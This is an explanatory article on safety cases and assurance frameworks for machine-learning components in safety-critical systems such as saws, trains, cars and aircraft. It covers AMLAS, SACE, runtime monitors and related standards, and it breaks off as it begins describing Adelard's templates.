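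The doubt comes from an environment and task too complex to describe completely, from data that may be unrepresentative or mislabelled, and from the complexity of the model. A confidence interval covers the chance variation in a test result, but not the possibility that the test pictures differ from the workshop or that the engineers measured the wrong property. Their assumptions may also become outdated, for example when a supplier introduces a new kind of glove.

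*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) concludes that machine learning, unlike traditional software, will require statistical arguments about remaining failures. Those statistics are useful only if engineers can also defend the assumptions behind them, and defending them still depends on judgement.

### Why integrity levels do not carry over

Adler and Kläs (2022) argue in *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* that it would be hard to justify admitting machine learning by adding it to the existing tables of integrity levels, with checks on training data in place of code reviews. The measures in those tables address faults in written code, but a neural network can fail to detect a gloved hand without containing any such fault.

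New measures for SIL 2 should presumably be as effective as the old ones, but the standards don't specify how effective the old ones are, because the failure rates for each level apply only to random hardware faults.

Even if the hardware targets were applied to machine learning, typical classifiers would miss the strictest one. A SIL 4 function that acts only rarely may fail in at most one of every 10,000 demands. Adler and Kläs put the usual error rate for common classification tasks between one in ten and one in 1,000, even after developers have taken many of the usual measures. The best of those rates would satisfy SIL 2. The figures are from 2022 and depend heavily on the task.

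The comparison looks worse for a function that runs continuously. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second and misclassifies one in 1,000 makes 108 errors an hour, while even SIL 1 allows at most 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures an hour. Most of the camera's errors would be harmless, because the next picture would correct them. But engineers have to show that for the particular system and can't rely on a general table of measures to do so.

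Adler and Kläs therefore propose a safety case. In it, the developers would argue that conventional software can't reasonably do the job and that the rest of the system limits the consequences of the model's failures. They would also claim that the model's dangerous failures are both as rare as reasonably practicable and rare enough to meet a target. One drawback, raised in their workshop with industry and accident insurers, is that two auditors might reach different verdicts on the same case. Checklists are also quicker and cheaper than safety cases.

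The missing numbers also make it hard to use conventional software as a baseline. If nobody knows how often SIL 2 software fails, a manufacturer can't show statistically that its AI is equally safe. At most, it can show that experts have similar confidence in both, which is a weaker claim.

### Safe AI and AI used safely

*Safe AI vs Safe use of AI* (Winther and Fredriksen, 2025) argues that much of the effort to prove AI safe is unnecessary. If conventional protection limits what the AI can do, engineers can treat the AI as a black box and concentrate on proving that the protection works. The German examiners effectively did this when they required the saw to keep its ordinary blade guard. The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) covers both the use of AI inside a safety function and the use of conventional safety functions to keep AI-controlled equipment safe. According to ISO/IEC, a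 more detailed series, TS 22440, was still in preparation in April 2026, when voting closed on a draft of its third part.

Suppose the owner of a chemical plant replaces its conventional controller with AI but leaves its independent emergency shutdown system unchanged. Winther and Fredriksen argue that the owner then only has to show that the new equipment can't interfere with the shutdown system. If the AI makes a mistake, the plant stops and loses production, which they regard as a problem of reliability, not safety.

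That is a little too optimistic, because the shutdown system can also fail. If it fails once in 200 demands and the old controller triggered it once every 20 years, an accident would occur about once in 4,000 years. If the AI triggers the same shutdown system every year, an accident would occur about once in 200 years. Winther and Fredriksen recommend a monitor that returns control to the old controller before the shutdown system has to act. They recommend it for reliability, but a claim of equivalent safety would also depend on it.

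Other systems have no separate shutdown system and rely on the old controller for safety. The monitor must then detect trouble and transfer control to the old controller before the system becomes unsafe. The old controller must be able to recover from that point, and neither the AI nor the monitor may cause the old controller to fail. Whether this works depends mainly on how fast the system can change.

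Take a drone that must stay inside a geofence, a boundary that it checks with satellite navigation. If it flies towards the boundary at speed *v*, the monitor takes time *t* to switch control, and the drone can brake at rate *a*, the monitor must intervene at a distance of at least

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*).

At 20 metres per second, with half a second to switch and braking of 4 metres per second squared, *d* is 60 metres. At 40 metres per second it is 220 metres, so the conventional system would control a fast drone in a small field most of the time.

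### What a monitor can check

A runtime monitor can check the operating conditions, the AI component's internal state or its behaviour. On the saw, a light meter could confirm that the workshop is bright enough. Checking whether a picture resembles the training pictures is much harder, and usually requires a monitor built from the same data as the AI. Monitors that check the internal state often rely on the network's own confidence scores, which Adelard warns against treating as probabilities.

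Monitoring behaviour is easier if engineers can define a safety envelope, a region in which the system is safe whatever the AI does. Operators can monitor a nuclear reactor with a few measurements of temperature, pressure, flow and nuclear activity, without modelling everything inside the core. A geofence is also a safety envelope. A small envelope is easier to enforce, but it may exclude the clever solutions that people wanted from AI.

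Another method is certificate checking, in which the AI supplies evidence along with its answer and a simpler program checks that evidence. This is useful when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. The checker can be small enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods, and it doesn't need its own sensors.

### A simulated train with two guards

The German research project KI-LOK tried certificate checking on an autonomous train in a shunting yard. In *Using Formal Models, Safety Shields and Certified Control* (2024), Gruteser, Roßbach and colleagues connected a real image-recognition network to a mathematical model of the yard. At each step, the simulation gave the network a picture of the track that matched the train's position and the signals' state. The train had to obey stop signals and proceed when a signal allowed it.

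The researchers added two guards, a certificate checker and a safety shield. The certificate checker used older image-processing methods to look for expected features, such as contours, in the part of the picture where the network had found a signal. If it didn't find them, it rejected the detection. The safety shield used a map of signal locations. It ignored detections anywhere else, and stopped the train if the network found nothing where the map showed a signal.

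They ran 500 simulations with each combination. A run ended when a dangerous situation arose or the train could go no further.

| Guards | Runs without a dangerous situation | Distance travelled (model units) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.4 |
| Certificate checker | 63.2% | 221.2 |
| Safety shield | 82.8% | 247.8 |
| Both | 63.0% | 216.8 |

Without a guard, the train was perfectly safe because the network kept detecting stop signals that weren't there, which made the train halt near the start. Either guard solved that problem, and the checker rejected every false detection.

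However, adding the checker to the shield more than doubled the share of dangerous runs, from 17.2% to 37%. The checker also rejected many correct detections. In some runs, the network correctly detected a proceed signal, which then changed back to stop. The network detected this change too, but the checker rejected the detection and the train drove past the signal. The shield didn't help because it no longer applied once the network had found a signal in the expected place.

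When the researchers exempted stop signals from checking, 80.4% of runs with the shield were safe. The difference from 82.8% is small enough to be due to chance. Discarding a doubtful "stop" makes the train less cautious, the opposite of discarding a doubtful "proceed".

These percentages come from a simulation and are not accident rates for a real train. The simulation used pictures sampled from videos, and a signal or other part of the environment changed at about a quarter of the steps, presumably far more often than in a real yard. The project aimed for a train at least as safe as one with a human driver, but the experiment had no human drivers for comparison. The experiment does show that two guards can be less safe than one, so engineers have to test guards together.

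### When conventional protection is enough

The saw is a favourable case because it has a simple safe state, with the blade below the table, and a capacitance sensor can detect a hand without the camera. The camera might still prevent injuries by reacting earlier, but the safety case wouldn't have to rely on it. The geofenced drone is similar because conventional navigation can check its position and conventional controls can turn it back.

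Bloomfield and Rushby call such systems "assuredly guarded" and contrast them with self-driving cars. A conventional program can act as a guard by checking whether a planned manoeuvre would hit any pedestrian on the car's internal map. But if the AI that draws the map has missed a pedestrian, the guard will approve a manoeuvre that would hit them. The guard therefore needs its own way to perceive pedestrians, and a good method will probably use machine learning too.

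Winther and Fredriksen suggest avoiding AI here by combining radar or laser sensors with simple rules for preventing collisions. Many cars already have automatic emergency braking, but the American Automobile Association tested current systems and found that they were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions and did nothing to prevent side-on collisions at junctions. A guard may not have to understand every kind of accident, because at the last second it can only brake or swerve, but it still has to detect the danger and choose the right response without braking hard for harmless shadows.

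Stopping can also be dangerous. A car that brakes suddenly on a motorway may be hit from behind, and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis interfered with emergency services. A guard that only prevents collisions would not register a car blocking a fire engine as a failure.

The alternative to stopping is to hand control to a backup. Winther and Fredriksen's designs use the conventional controller that the AI replaced. Adelard considers such a backup unlikely in most cases, because people tend to choose AI for jobs that conventional systems can't do. The backup is then usually a person, who has to notice the problem, understand it and act in time. A control-room operator may have several minutes for this, but a safety driver in an autonomous car may have only a second or two.

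Designers can sometimes change the system's task instead. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an autonomous shuttle bus on its own isolated track, which wouldn't need sophisticated AI to recognise other road users, but couldn't pick people up on ordinary streets. A bus that runs on ordinary streets has to recognise cyclists and pedestrians, and its manufacturer needs a safety case for the AI that recognises them.

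## Frameworks for building an AI safety case

The manufacturer can start from a published framework, which sets out the work to do and the argument that the results should support. One of the most detailed is AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), from the University of York. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) introduced it in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, and Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) updated it in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*. AMLAS is mainly for components that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they are put into use, like the network that detects hands for the saw. It isn't designed for large language models, but a later York proposal, the BIG argument, covers them.

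### The six stages of AMLAS

Engineers work through the stages of AMLAS while they develop the component, and go back to an earlier stage when a later one reveals a problem. At the end of each stage they fill in a safety case pattern, a reusable piece of argument in GSN with blanks for the details of the system. The completed patterns link together into a safety case for the component. For the saw, the stages might look like this:

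| Stage | Main inputs | Main outputs | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole saw; descriptions of the saw, workshop and detector | Safety requirements for the detector | The detector meets its safety requirements in the defined environment |
| 2. Safety requirements | The detector's requirements; descriptions of the saw and workshop | Measurable requirements for the network; results of checking them | The network's requirements preserve the intent of the detector's, and the network meets them |
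| 3. Data | The network's requirements | Three sets of labelled pictures; results of checking them | The data are sufficient to develop and verify the network |
| 4. Learning | The network's requirements; development and internal test pictures | The trained network; a development log; internal test results | The development of the network is sufficient |
| 5. Verification | The network and its requirements; verification pictures | Verification results; a justification of the pictures used | The network meets its requirements on pictures that its developers never used |
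| 6. Deployment | The network; descriptions of the saw, its hardware and the workshop | A log of assumptions; integration test results | The detector still meets its safety requirements once it is in the saw |

**Scoping.** Engineers decide what the detector has to do for the saw to be safe, without yet assuming that it will be a neural network. Suppose the camera takes 30 pictures a second and the detector may use three of them to find a hand, which takes a tenth of a second. If computing the answer and stopping the blade take another tenth, a hand moving at 2 metres per second travels 40 centimetres in those two tenths of a second. The detector therefore has to find any hand within 40 centimetres of the blade.

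The engineers also have to decide how many hands the detector may miss. For a car that must recognise stop signs, Paterson and colleagues suggest that engineers could set the acceptable number of missed signs per 1,000 miles by comparison with a careful and competent driver, then use the number of signs over that distance to work out the acceptable chance of missing each one. If bad adjustment made the saw's ordinary guard fail to protect the hand in one of every 1,000 dangerous approaches, the engineers could require the detector to miss at most one approaching hand in 1,000.

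**Safety requirements.** The engineers next translate that figure into requirements for the network, which classifies one picture at a time. These requirements depend on how the rest of the saw uses the network's outputs. The table below assumes that the network finds a hand in 99% of the pictures that contain one, that its errors are independent, and that the operator will tolerate one false stop in a 40-hour week, during which the camera takes 4.3 million pictures.

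| The blade stops if the network reports a hand in | Approaching hands missed | False detections allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of the three pictures | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 4.3 million pictures |
| Any two of the three pictures | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 2,900 pictures |
| Two successive pictures of the three | 1 in 100 | 1 in 2,100 pictures |

Stopping on a single detection misses the fewest hands, but the network would need an extremely low false alarm rate. Waiting for two successive detections misses ten times as many hands as the requirement allows. The engineers might therefore choose to stop when the network detects a hand in any two of three pictures, and require it to find 99% of hands with at most one false detection in 2,900 pictures.

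AMLAS calls these performance requirements. Under AMLAS, engineers must also set robustness requirements, which specify the conditions in which the detector must perform this well. The 99% could apply separately to bare and gloved hands, to each skin colour, to clean and dusty lenses, and to every permitted level of light. This matters because real errors are not independent, as the earlier example of the unusual glove showed. Experts can review the requirements, or engineers can test them by simulating a saw whose detector only just meets them and seeing whether the simulated hands stay safe.

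Translation can also lose information. In the stop-sign example, the detector must find a sign in 95% of video frames within 80 metres, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and locate signs to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues combine these into one requirement, a mean average precision (a common score for object detectors) of at least 0.90. A network could reach that score but miss too many signs, so the engineers still have to show that it meets all three original requirements.

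The AMLAS criteria for data are relevance, accuracy, balance and completeness. Relevant pictures for the saw come from the same type of camera as the saw uses, in the same position above the blade. Accurate labels enclose the whole hand, including fingers partly hidden by the wood. Balanced data contain enough examples of everything the network has to tell apart, such as hands, offcuts and empty gloves lying on the table.

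Complete data cover all the conditions in the robustness requirements, and collecting them soon becomes expensive. The stop-sign example has six features, such as rain and damage to the sign, each with three or four settings. That gives 1,728 combinations, and the developers need pictures of every one that can occur. When they find too few pictures of heavy rain, they add synthetic ones.

The developers train the network on one set of pictures and use a second for internal tests. People independent of the developers must collect and manage a third set for verification.

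**Learning.** The developers train many candidate networks and record in a log why they chose each design and training method. Several candidates may pass the internal tests, and if one misses slightly fewer hands while another gives fewer false alarms, the developers have to justify their choice by its effect on the saw. Reusing a network from a similar job can save a lot of training, but the log should explain why the jobs are similar enough.

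**Verification.** People outside the development team then try to make the network fail. Their pictures don't have to be balanced and should include more than the usual share of difficult cases, such as brown gloves on brown wood under a layer of sawdust. They may also use formal verification, which proves mathematically that certain changes to a picture cannot alter the network's answer. In the stop-sign example, engineers model fog as a disturbance of adjustable strength and find the strength at which the network stops meeting its requirement. For the saw, they could do the same with dimmer light. Such a proof covers only the pictures they start from and the kind of disturbance they model, and the methods can't yet handle many of the large networks used in industry.

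**Deployment.** The network may behave differently on the saw's small processor, which might store its internal numbers less precisely than the computer that trained it. The engineers therefore repeat the verification tests on the saw's hardware. They also list the assumptions that have to remain true in use and plan how to monitor them, so that someone notices if, for example, the lens gets dirty or workshops start buying a new kind of glove. Monitoring can also send the engineers back to the first stage. Paterson and colleagues report that using an AI system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed hazards that its designers hadn't identified, and the team had to revise its hazard analysis.

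Following AMLAS produces a lot of paperwork. According to *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for an experimental pedestrian-braking system, the process results in 34 items of evidence.

### From the component to the whole system

The first AMLAS pattern contains the important assumption that the engineers responsible for the whole system have identified the right requirements for the component. If they forgot that the operator's colleague might reach in from the far side of the table, a detector that worked perfectly but only on the operator's side would still satisfy its safety case.

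Another York framework, SACE (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments), helps engineers justify that assumption. *The Safety of Autonomy* divides it into eight phases. Engineers define the operating context, search it for hazardous scenarios and write a safe operating concept, a general description of how the system will stay safe. For the saw, the concept might be that the blade drops whenever a hand comes near and can't start while anything blocks the camera. The engineers use this concept to derive safety requirements and design the system. In the design phase, they apply AMLAS separately to each component that learns and use conventional methods for the rest.

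The remaining phases deal with component failures, use outside the intended context (such as the owner carrying the saw outdoors at dusk), and verification of the whole system. Under AMLAS, engineers plan how to detect that the network is outside its safe range, while SACE requires them to work out what the whole saw should do when that happens.

Two further methods connect SACE to AMLAS. One looks for ways the system could misunderstand its surroundings, and the other looks for dangerous decisions it could make even if it understood them perfectly. The second method is almost trivial for a saw that only has to drop its blade, but it matters much more for a driverless car, which can detect every cyclist and still pull out too early.

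Another company often supplies the detector. Adler and Kläs recommend modular cases, in which the supplier guarantees certain behaviour under stated assumptions and the manufacturer shows that those assumptions hold. For example, an infrared camera that finds workers by their body heat works only if their clothing lets enough heat through. No other component can ensure that, so the assumption becomes a restriction on what people may wear near the machine.

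### Standards for road vehicles and machinery

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies to AI in road vehicles. A PAS (publicly available specification) is provisional, and ISO can later make it a full standard or withdraw it. ISO/PAS 8800 builds on ISO 26262, the car industry's version of IEC 61508. ISO 26262 deals mainly with malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers performance insufficiencies. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) describes the lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800. Developers identify hazards specific to the AI, define its boundaries within the vehicle, check the quality and coverage of the data, monitor the AI in use and improve it with what they learn on the road. These steps resemble those of AMLAS, which Paterson and colleagues list among the influences on ISO/PAS 8800. The specification ties the steps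 to procedures that car makers already follow, and treats using road experience in development as a normal part of the work.

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, helps people judge whether a safety case is complete. It appeared in April 2020, and a third edition followed in 2023. It contains long lists of topics that a case should address, and authors who leave out a required topic have to explain why it doesn't apply. After reading a prompt about road users, for example, the author of a bus's safety case might consider people in wheelchairs or carnival costumes. The standard doesn't set a pass mark for driving performance or prescribe a design.

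UL 4600 also calls for safety performance indicators, which are measurements that can show that a claim in the case is false. If one claim is that the bus's camera rarely misses cyclists, the operator could count how often the laser sensor detects a cyclist that the camera missed. Indicators are useful because they may reveal, before an accident, a danger that nobody thought to list.

VDE-AR-E 2842-61 is a set of German application rules whose first part appeared in July 2020. It divides development into three levels. The solution level covers the product together with the people and surroundings it affects, such as the saw, its operator and the habits of the workshop. The system level covers the saw itself, including its camera, computer and brake. The technology level covers the neural network and the methods needed to develop it. The rules address trustworthiness, which is broader than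 safety, so one assurance case might also include an argument that a system treats people fairly. A saw whose detector works worse on dark skin is both unfair and unsafe.

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is for functional safety in general, including machinery, and has separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. According to the scope in DIN's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers AI inside a safety function, conventional protection around AI, and AI that helps engineers design or check a safety function. For example, if an AI tool wrote the program for the saw's brake, the finished saw might contain no machine learning, and AMLAS would not apply. The draft specification is meant to be used with existing standards such as IEC 61508, not to replace them.

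### Learning assurance in aviation

In aircraft engineering, learning assurance is the planned work that gives engineers adequate confidence that they have found and corrected the errors in a learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements and cope with new inputs and small disturbances. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, of the aerospace companies Leonardo, Airbus and Collins, explain the idea in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*.

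Conventional development follows a V-shaped process, from the requirements down to the code and back up through tests of larger and larger parts. Learning assurance turns this into a W. In the first V, engineers define the requirements, manage the data, train the model and verify it. In the second, they build the model into the aircraft's software and hardware and check that it still performs as it did before. They then apply a conventional standard to the resulting software, much as they would to any other software.

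A joint committee of the European standards body EUROCAE and its American counterpart SAE International is turning this approach into a standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments, and the committee's August presentation, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), then gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists it as a draft, with a later target of 31 December 2026.

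The first issue will cover only supervised learning that ends before the component enters service. Aviation grades components from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, down to E, where it would not affect safety, and the draft goes no higher than level C. Engineers therefore couldn't use it for a neural network whose failure alone might bring down an airliner. Companion reports on reinforcement learning and example applications are due in June 2027.

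The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) main concern is that the draft be ready in time for its own rules on AI. The FAA objects that the draft concentrates on the development process and says too little about evaluating the finished model. A well-run process makes a good model more likely, but a regulator can't tell from it how often the model will be wrong. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA expects applicants to set requirements for properties such as the model's expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input, and then to show that the deployed system meets them.

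### What "sufficient" means

AMLAS has a similar problem. Many of its claims are that something is "sufficient", such as the data, the development or the integration tests, and these judgements depend on one another. A data set with few gloved hands may be good enough if the network recognises gloved hands anyway, or if the workshop bans gloves. A miss rate of 1% may be good enough if the labels are correct, but not if the labellers overlooked the same half-hidden hands as the network did.

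*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) points out that developers who follow AMLAS justify and document shortcomings in their data but do not estimate how much those shortcomings affect the network's performance. A reviewer could therefore accept every sub-claim as reasonable and still not know whether together they show that the detector is safe.

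Their alternative splits the case near the top into two arguments, each with its own criterion for acceptable risk. One argument is that the risk is as low as reasonably practicable. The other is that the probability of a dangerous failure is below a fixed target, which engineers can derive from minimum endogenous mortality or a positive risk balance.

Neither criterion is enough by itself. A recogniser that misses one stop sign in 200 may be the best anyone can reasonably build and still be too dangerous for a driverless car. A warning system for a very small risk might have a target so easy that a careless developer could meet it, but the developer would still have to do better to satisfy the first argument.

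The division also determines which claim each piece of evidence supports. Careful training supports the claim that the developers did what was practicable. They can stop when further work would cost too much for the improvement it brings, so each training method doesn't need its own pass mark. Careful training doesn't prove that the network meets the target, so the developers also need statistical tests and evidence about how people will use the system.

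In simplified form, the condition for meeting the target is

*p*_test × (1 − *p*_out) + *p*_out ≤ *p*_target.

Here *p*_test is an upper limit, calculated from tests, on the failure rate in the intended conditions, and *p*_out is the probability that the system is operating outside those conditions. Nobody can test everything that might happen outside them, so the formula uses the worst case, in which the system always fails there.

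Kläs and colleagues apply this to a detector that must be shown, with 99.99% confidence, to miss at most 0.2% of stop signs. To pass a test with 100,000 pictures of stop signs, it can miss no more than 148. The limit is lower than 200, which is 0.2% of the pictures, because a worse detector might do well by luck. The detector is meant for German roads, but the car might cross into France, or the design of the signs might change. If such differences affect one picture in 2,000, the limit on *p*_test falls from 0.2% to about 0.15%, and by the same method the detector can miss only about 105 signs in the test.

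The effect could be larger for the saw, whose target was one missed hand in 1,000. If one approach in 500 happens in light that is too dim, the detector can't meet the target under this formula, even if it never misses a hand in testing. More training would waste money, and the manufacturer would do better to fit a light meter that keeps the blade from starting in the dark. Someone reading the separate AMLAS claims about the network and its deployment would see this trade-off only by combining the numbers.

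Kläs and colleagues also want to include runtime monitors and errors in the test labels. A missed sign counts as a dangerous failure only if the detector gives no warning that it may be wrong. A monitor that catches some of the misses could therefore help a system meet a target that the network's test results alone could not support.

However, the numbers depend partly on judgment. Kläs and colleagues acknowledge that engineers usually can't determine *p*_out from statistics alone and need pessimistic estimates from experts. The formula also requires test pictures that represent normal use, whereas verification pictures under AMLAS deliberately include a higher share of difficult cases, so a miss rate measured on them can't go straight into the formula. A manufacturer would need both sets of pictures, or would have to know how common each difficult case is in normal use and adjust the miss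 rate.

Paterson and colleagues do not reply to this criticism directly in the 2025 version of AMLAS, but they concede much of the point by listing as open questions how to define precise metrics for safety requirements and how to justify data criteria on safety grounds. They also criticise earlier templates, including a quantitative one, for not showing developers how to connect their daily work to the safety case. That is a fair defence of AMLAS, because a formula for the permitted number of misses doesn't show developers how to collect pictures or train a network. The two approaches seem compatible, since a manufacturer could follow the AMLAS stages and use the formula to set their thresholds.

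### Comparison or acceptable risk

The frameworks differ less in their steps than in where the standard of safety comes from.

| Framework | Basis for "safe enough" | Comparison with a conventional system |
|---|---|---|
| AMLAS | Criteria in the safety requirements for the whole system | Optional |
| SACE | Acceptable safety in the defined context | Not required |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | No unreasonable risk | Not required |
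| UL 4600 | Criteria that the manufacturer states and defends | Optional |
| VDE-AR-E 2842-61 | Acceptable risk, alongside other aspects of trustworthiness | Not required |
| ISO/IEC TS 22440 (draft) | Acceptable risk under the functional safety standard used with it | Not required |
| ED-324/ARP6983 (draft) | The aircraft's existing safety objectives | Indirect, through the same objectives as conventional equipment |
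| Kläs and colleagues | As low as reasonably practicable, plus a numerical target | Only if the target comes from a positive risk balance |

Aviation comes closest to requiring a comparison with conventional systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA expects AI to meet the same safety benchmarks as equivalent traditional systems, and that EASA's measures are meant to give as much confidence as conventional development does. But these are comparisons of requirements and confidence, not of accident rates.

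The 2021 AMLAS guidance by Hawkins and colleagues lists three possible sources of acceptance criteria: an existing system, existing standards, and the views of experts, users and other stakeholders. In the saw example, the limit of one missed hand in 1,000 came from the imagined failure rate of the ordinary guard. If the engineers had taken the same figure from a standard, they could have carried out all the later stages in the same way, but the safety case would not show that the camera protects hands as well as the guard does. To claim that, the manufacturer would have to measure how often the ordinary guard fails in real workshops, which none of these frameworks requires.

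## Extracting shared process steps from existing safety cases

The saw manufacturer can also learn from other people's safety cases. If teams working on cars, trains and medical scanners all checked the labels on their training images, it should probably check its labels too. Several groups have looked for such shared steps. Most studied papers, standards or their own projects, because companies publish few complete safety cases.

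### From documents to steps

A safety case mostly records results, so readers have to infer the process from them. In *Assurance Argument Patterns and Processes for Machine Learning in Safety-Related Systems*, Picardi, Paterson and colleagues instead start with an activity, then identify the evidence it produces and the claim that evidence supports. Their five-stage process, a forerunner of AMLAS, came from discussions with experts in organisations that develop machine learning for safety-related tasks.

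In one of their examples, a component has to recognise medical conditions in scans from British hospitals, which use four models of MRI machine. The developers gather scans from all four, then check the training set as evidence that the data are complete. A researcher who had only the finished safety case would see the claim and the check, but would have to infer that someone first listed the machines in use. The table shows this example beside an invented case for a train.

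| | Hospital scanner | Train camera (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The training data are complete | The pictures represent the whole fleet |
| Argument | The data include every model of machine in use | The data include every type of camera in use |
| Evidence | Check of the scans by machine model | Inventory of the pictures by camera type |
| Activity | List the machines and gather scans from each | List the cameras and gather pictures from each |
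| Shared step | List the equipment in use and collect data from every type | (same) |

The first step is to choose a corpus, the set of documents to compare, and a careless choice can leave out whole industries. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022) excluded papers whose title, abstract or keywords contained words such as "drug", "insurance" or "asset", to remove research on medicines and finance. This filter would probably also have removed a paper about an AI-controlled drug pump.

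Researchers then code each document by marking every relevant passage as a claim, argument, piece of evidence or activity and giving it a short label. Ideally, two people do this separately and compare their labels, because many passages are ambiguous. For example, "We tested the camera in three workshops" describes an activity, but it may also be the only evidence for a claim about lighting.

Anyone extracting shared steps from safety cases then has to reconcile their terms. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem at the US Department of Defense, where safety engineers talk about hazards and mishaps, security specialists about threats and exploits, and lawyers about compliance with directives. The same word can also mean different things. In AMLAS, an objective can be an activity, such as integrating the model into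 the system, while in *Safety Assurance Objectives for Autonomous Systems*, by a working group of the Safety Critical Systems Club (2022), it is an intended outcome.

Diagrams cause similar trouble because organisations follow different graphical conventions, according to *Evaluating Assurance Cases as Text-Attributed Graphs for Structure and Provenance Analysis* (2026). *Formal Evidence Generation for Assurance Cases for Robotic Software Models* (2026) notes that a common data model called SACM can represent both GSN and CAE. Converting every case to SACM would put them in one format, but someone would still have to check whether two teams mean the same thing by "robust".

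The researchers can now compare the steps from different cases and abstract the common ones. How many cases share a step depends on how broadly it is described. "Gather scans from all four MRI models" might appear in one case, "check that the data cover the equipment in use" in ten, and "provide evidence" in all of them. Broad enough labels can produce almost any amount of agreement, so it is safer to fix the labels before counting.

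Finally, engineers who had no part in the extraction should try the resulting process on a system outside the corpus. It would be best to choose a system with a known fault and see whether the steps lead them to it. I know of nobody who has done that. The Safety Critical Systems Club's working group came closest

 when it applied the 2020 edition of its objectives to a number of projects. The experience led the Safety Critical Systems Club to reword one objective and drop another as unnecessary, which tidied the list but doesn't show that it is complete.

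### Two literature reviews

Silva Neto's group searched five academic databases in August 2022 and found 5,090 references that connected safety with AI. They ruled out 4,112 based on titles, abstracts and keywords. Of the rest, 329 dealt with assuring the safety of AI systems. The researchers read these in full and answered the same six questions about each, including which AI techniques it considered, how it handled safety assurance and what weaknesses it had. They also scored each paper from 0 to 6 for its quality and its value to the review, and rated 144 papers high, 70 medium and 115 low. Many of the low-scoring papers were borderline ones they had kept as a precaution.

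Silva Neto and colleagues sorted the work into five approaches: testing the system from outside, enclosing it in a safety envelope, designing AI that fails safely, analysing its internal workings with the help of explainable AI, and running an assurance process through the system's whole life. Only the last is a process, and the others are techniques that might be used within one. A manufacturer can therefore learn from the review which tools exist, but not in what order to use them.

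A later review, *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), examines the structure of the arguments in more depth. The researchers, mainly at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, found 1,235 papers in four digital libraries and another 807 by following citations from nine seed papers. They removed duplicates and applied their criteria, which left 77. They then added 46 from the references of the papers that came from the libraries and dropped 11 for low quality, leaving 112.

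They sorted the contents into types of claim, argument and evidence, and listed the papers that explicitly use each type. They also added seven papers that their search had missed. Counting the entries in their lists, without those seven, gives these totals:

| Part of the case | Type | What it might be for the saw | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Assertion-based | The camera is safe, or at least as safe as the guard | 33 |
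| Claim | Constrained | The camera is safe in a well-lit indoor workshop | 26 |
| Claim | Capability-based | The software has no means of restarting the blade | 16 |
| Argument | Demonstrative | Several layers of protection together meet the requirement | 38 |
| Argument | Normative | The developers followed a recognised standard | 22 |
| Argument | Risk-based | The estimated risk is below a limit | 17 |
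| Argument | Causal | The developers found and removed the cause of earlier failures | 13 |
| Argument | Capability-oriented | Built-in limits keep the software from doing harm | 12 |
| Argument | Comparative | The camera misses no more hands than the guard | 9 |
| Evidence | Empirical | Trials with many different hands | 42 |
| Evidence | Model-based | A simulation of accidents | 20 |
| Evidence | Expert-derived | Structured judgements by safety engineers | 18 |
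| Evidence | Operational | Logs from saws in use | 17 |
| Evidence | Formal | A proof about the brake controller | 14 |
| Evidence | Comparative | A trial of the camera against the guard | 8 |
| Evidence | Mechanistic | An analysis of what the network responds to | 6 |

A paper can appear in more than one row. A claim of equivalent safety needs a comparison, but comparisons are rare. Only five papers appear under both comparative arguments and comparative evidence, and one of those is about fairness. Lee and colleagues also found that authors who claim a system is "no worse" than a baseline often don't say whether anyone has shown the baseline to be safe, or how large a difference would matter.

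They report two other common gaps. Many authors don't say how recent, independent or reproducible their evidence is, and at most 10% of the studies connect claims to monitoring in use and to decisions about what to do with the results. For the saw, the second gap would mean collecting logs of missed hands without deciding how many misses should stop sales.

The counts depend heavily on how the researchers coded the papers. Besides explicit uses of each type of argument, Lee and colleagues list papers that seem to fit a type without using the term. Including these raises the number of papers with normative arguments from 22 to 66 and the number with demonstrative arguments only from 38 to 41, which changes the most common type. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that inferring a type this way invites bias.

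Some of the references also seem to be wrong. An example of barriers against exfiltration (theft of data or a model) has the reference number of a paper by Burton and Herd on assurance uncertainty, and an example of adversarial testing has the number of a 1998 doctoral thesis. The numbering may have changed between drafts. Even so, small differences between the rows don't mean much.

A bigger limitation is that the corpus is mostly papers about safety cases. It includes a few safety cases for particular systems, such as an AI tool for diagnosing prostate cancer, alongside theses, software tools and even literature reviews, which the selection criteria were meant to exclude. The frequencies describe what researchers write about, which may be quite different from what manufacturers do.

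### Templates from practice

The consultancy Adelard started closer to real cases. Its engineers build arguments from five kinds of block, which earlier researchers identified by analysing actual safety cases. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) used these blocks in a set of templates for Britain's defence laboratory, Dstl. On the saw, the blocks might work as follows:

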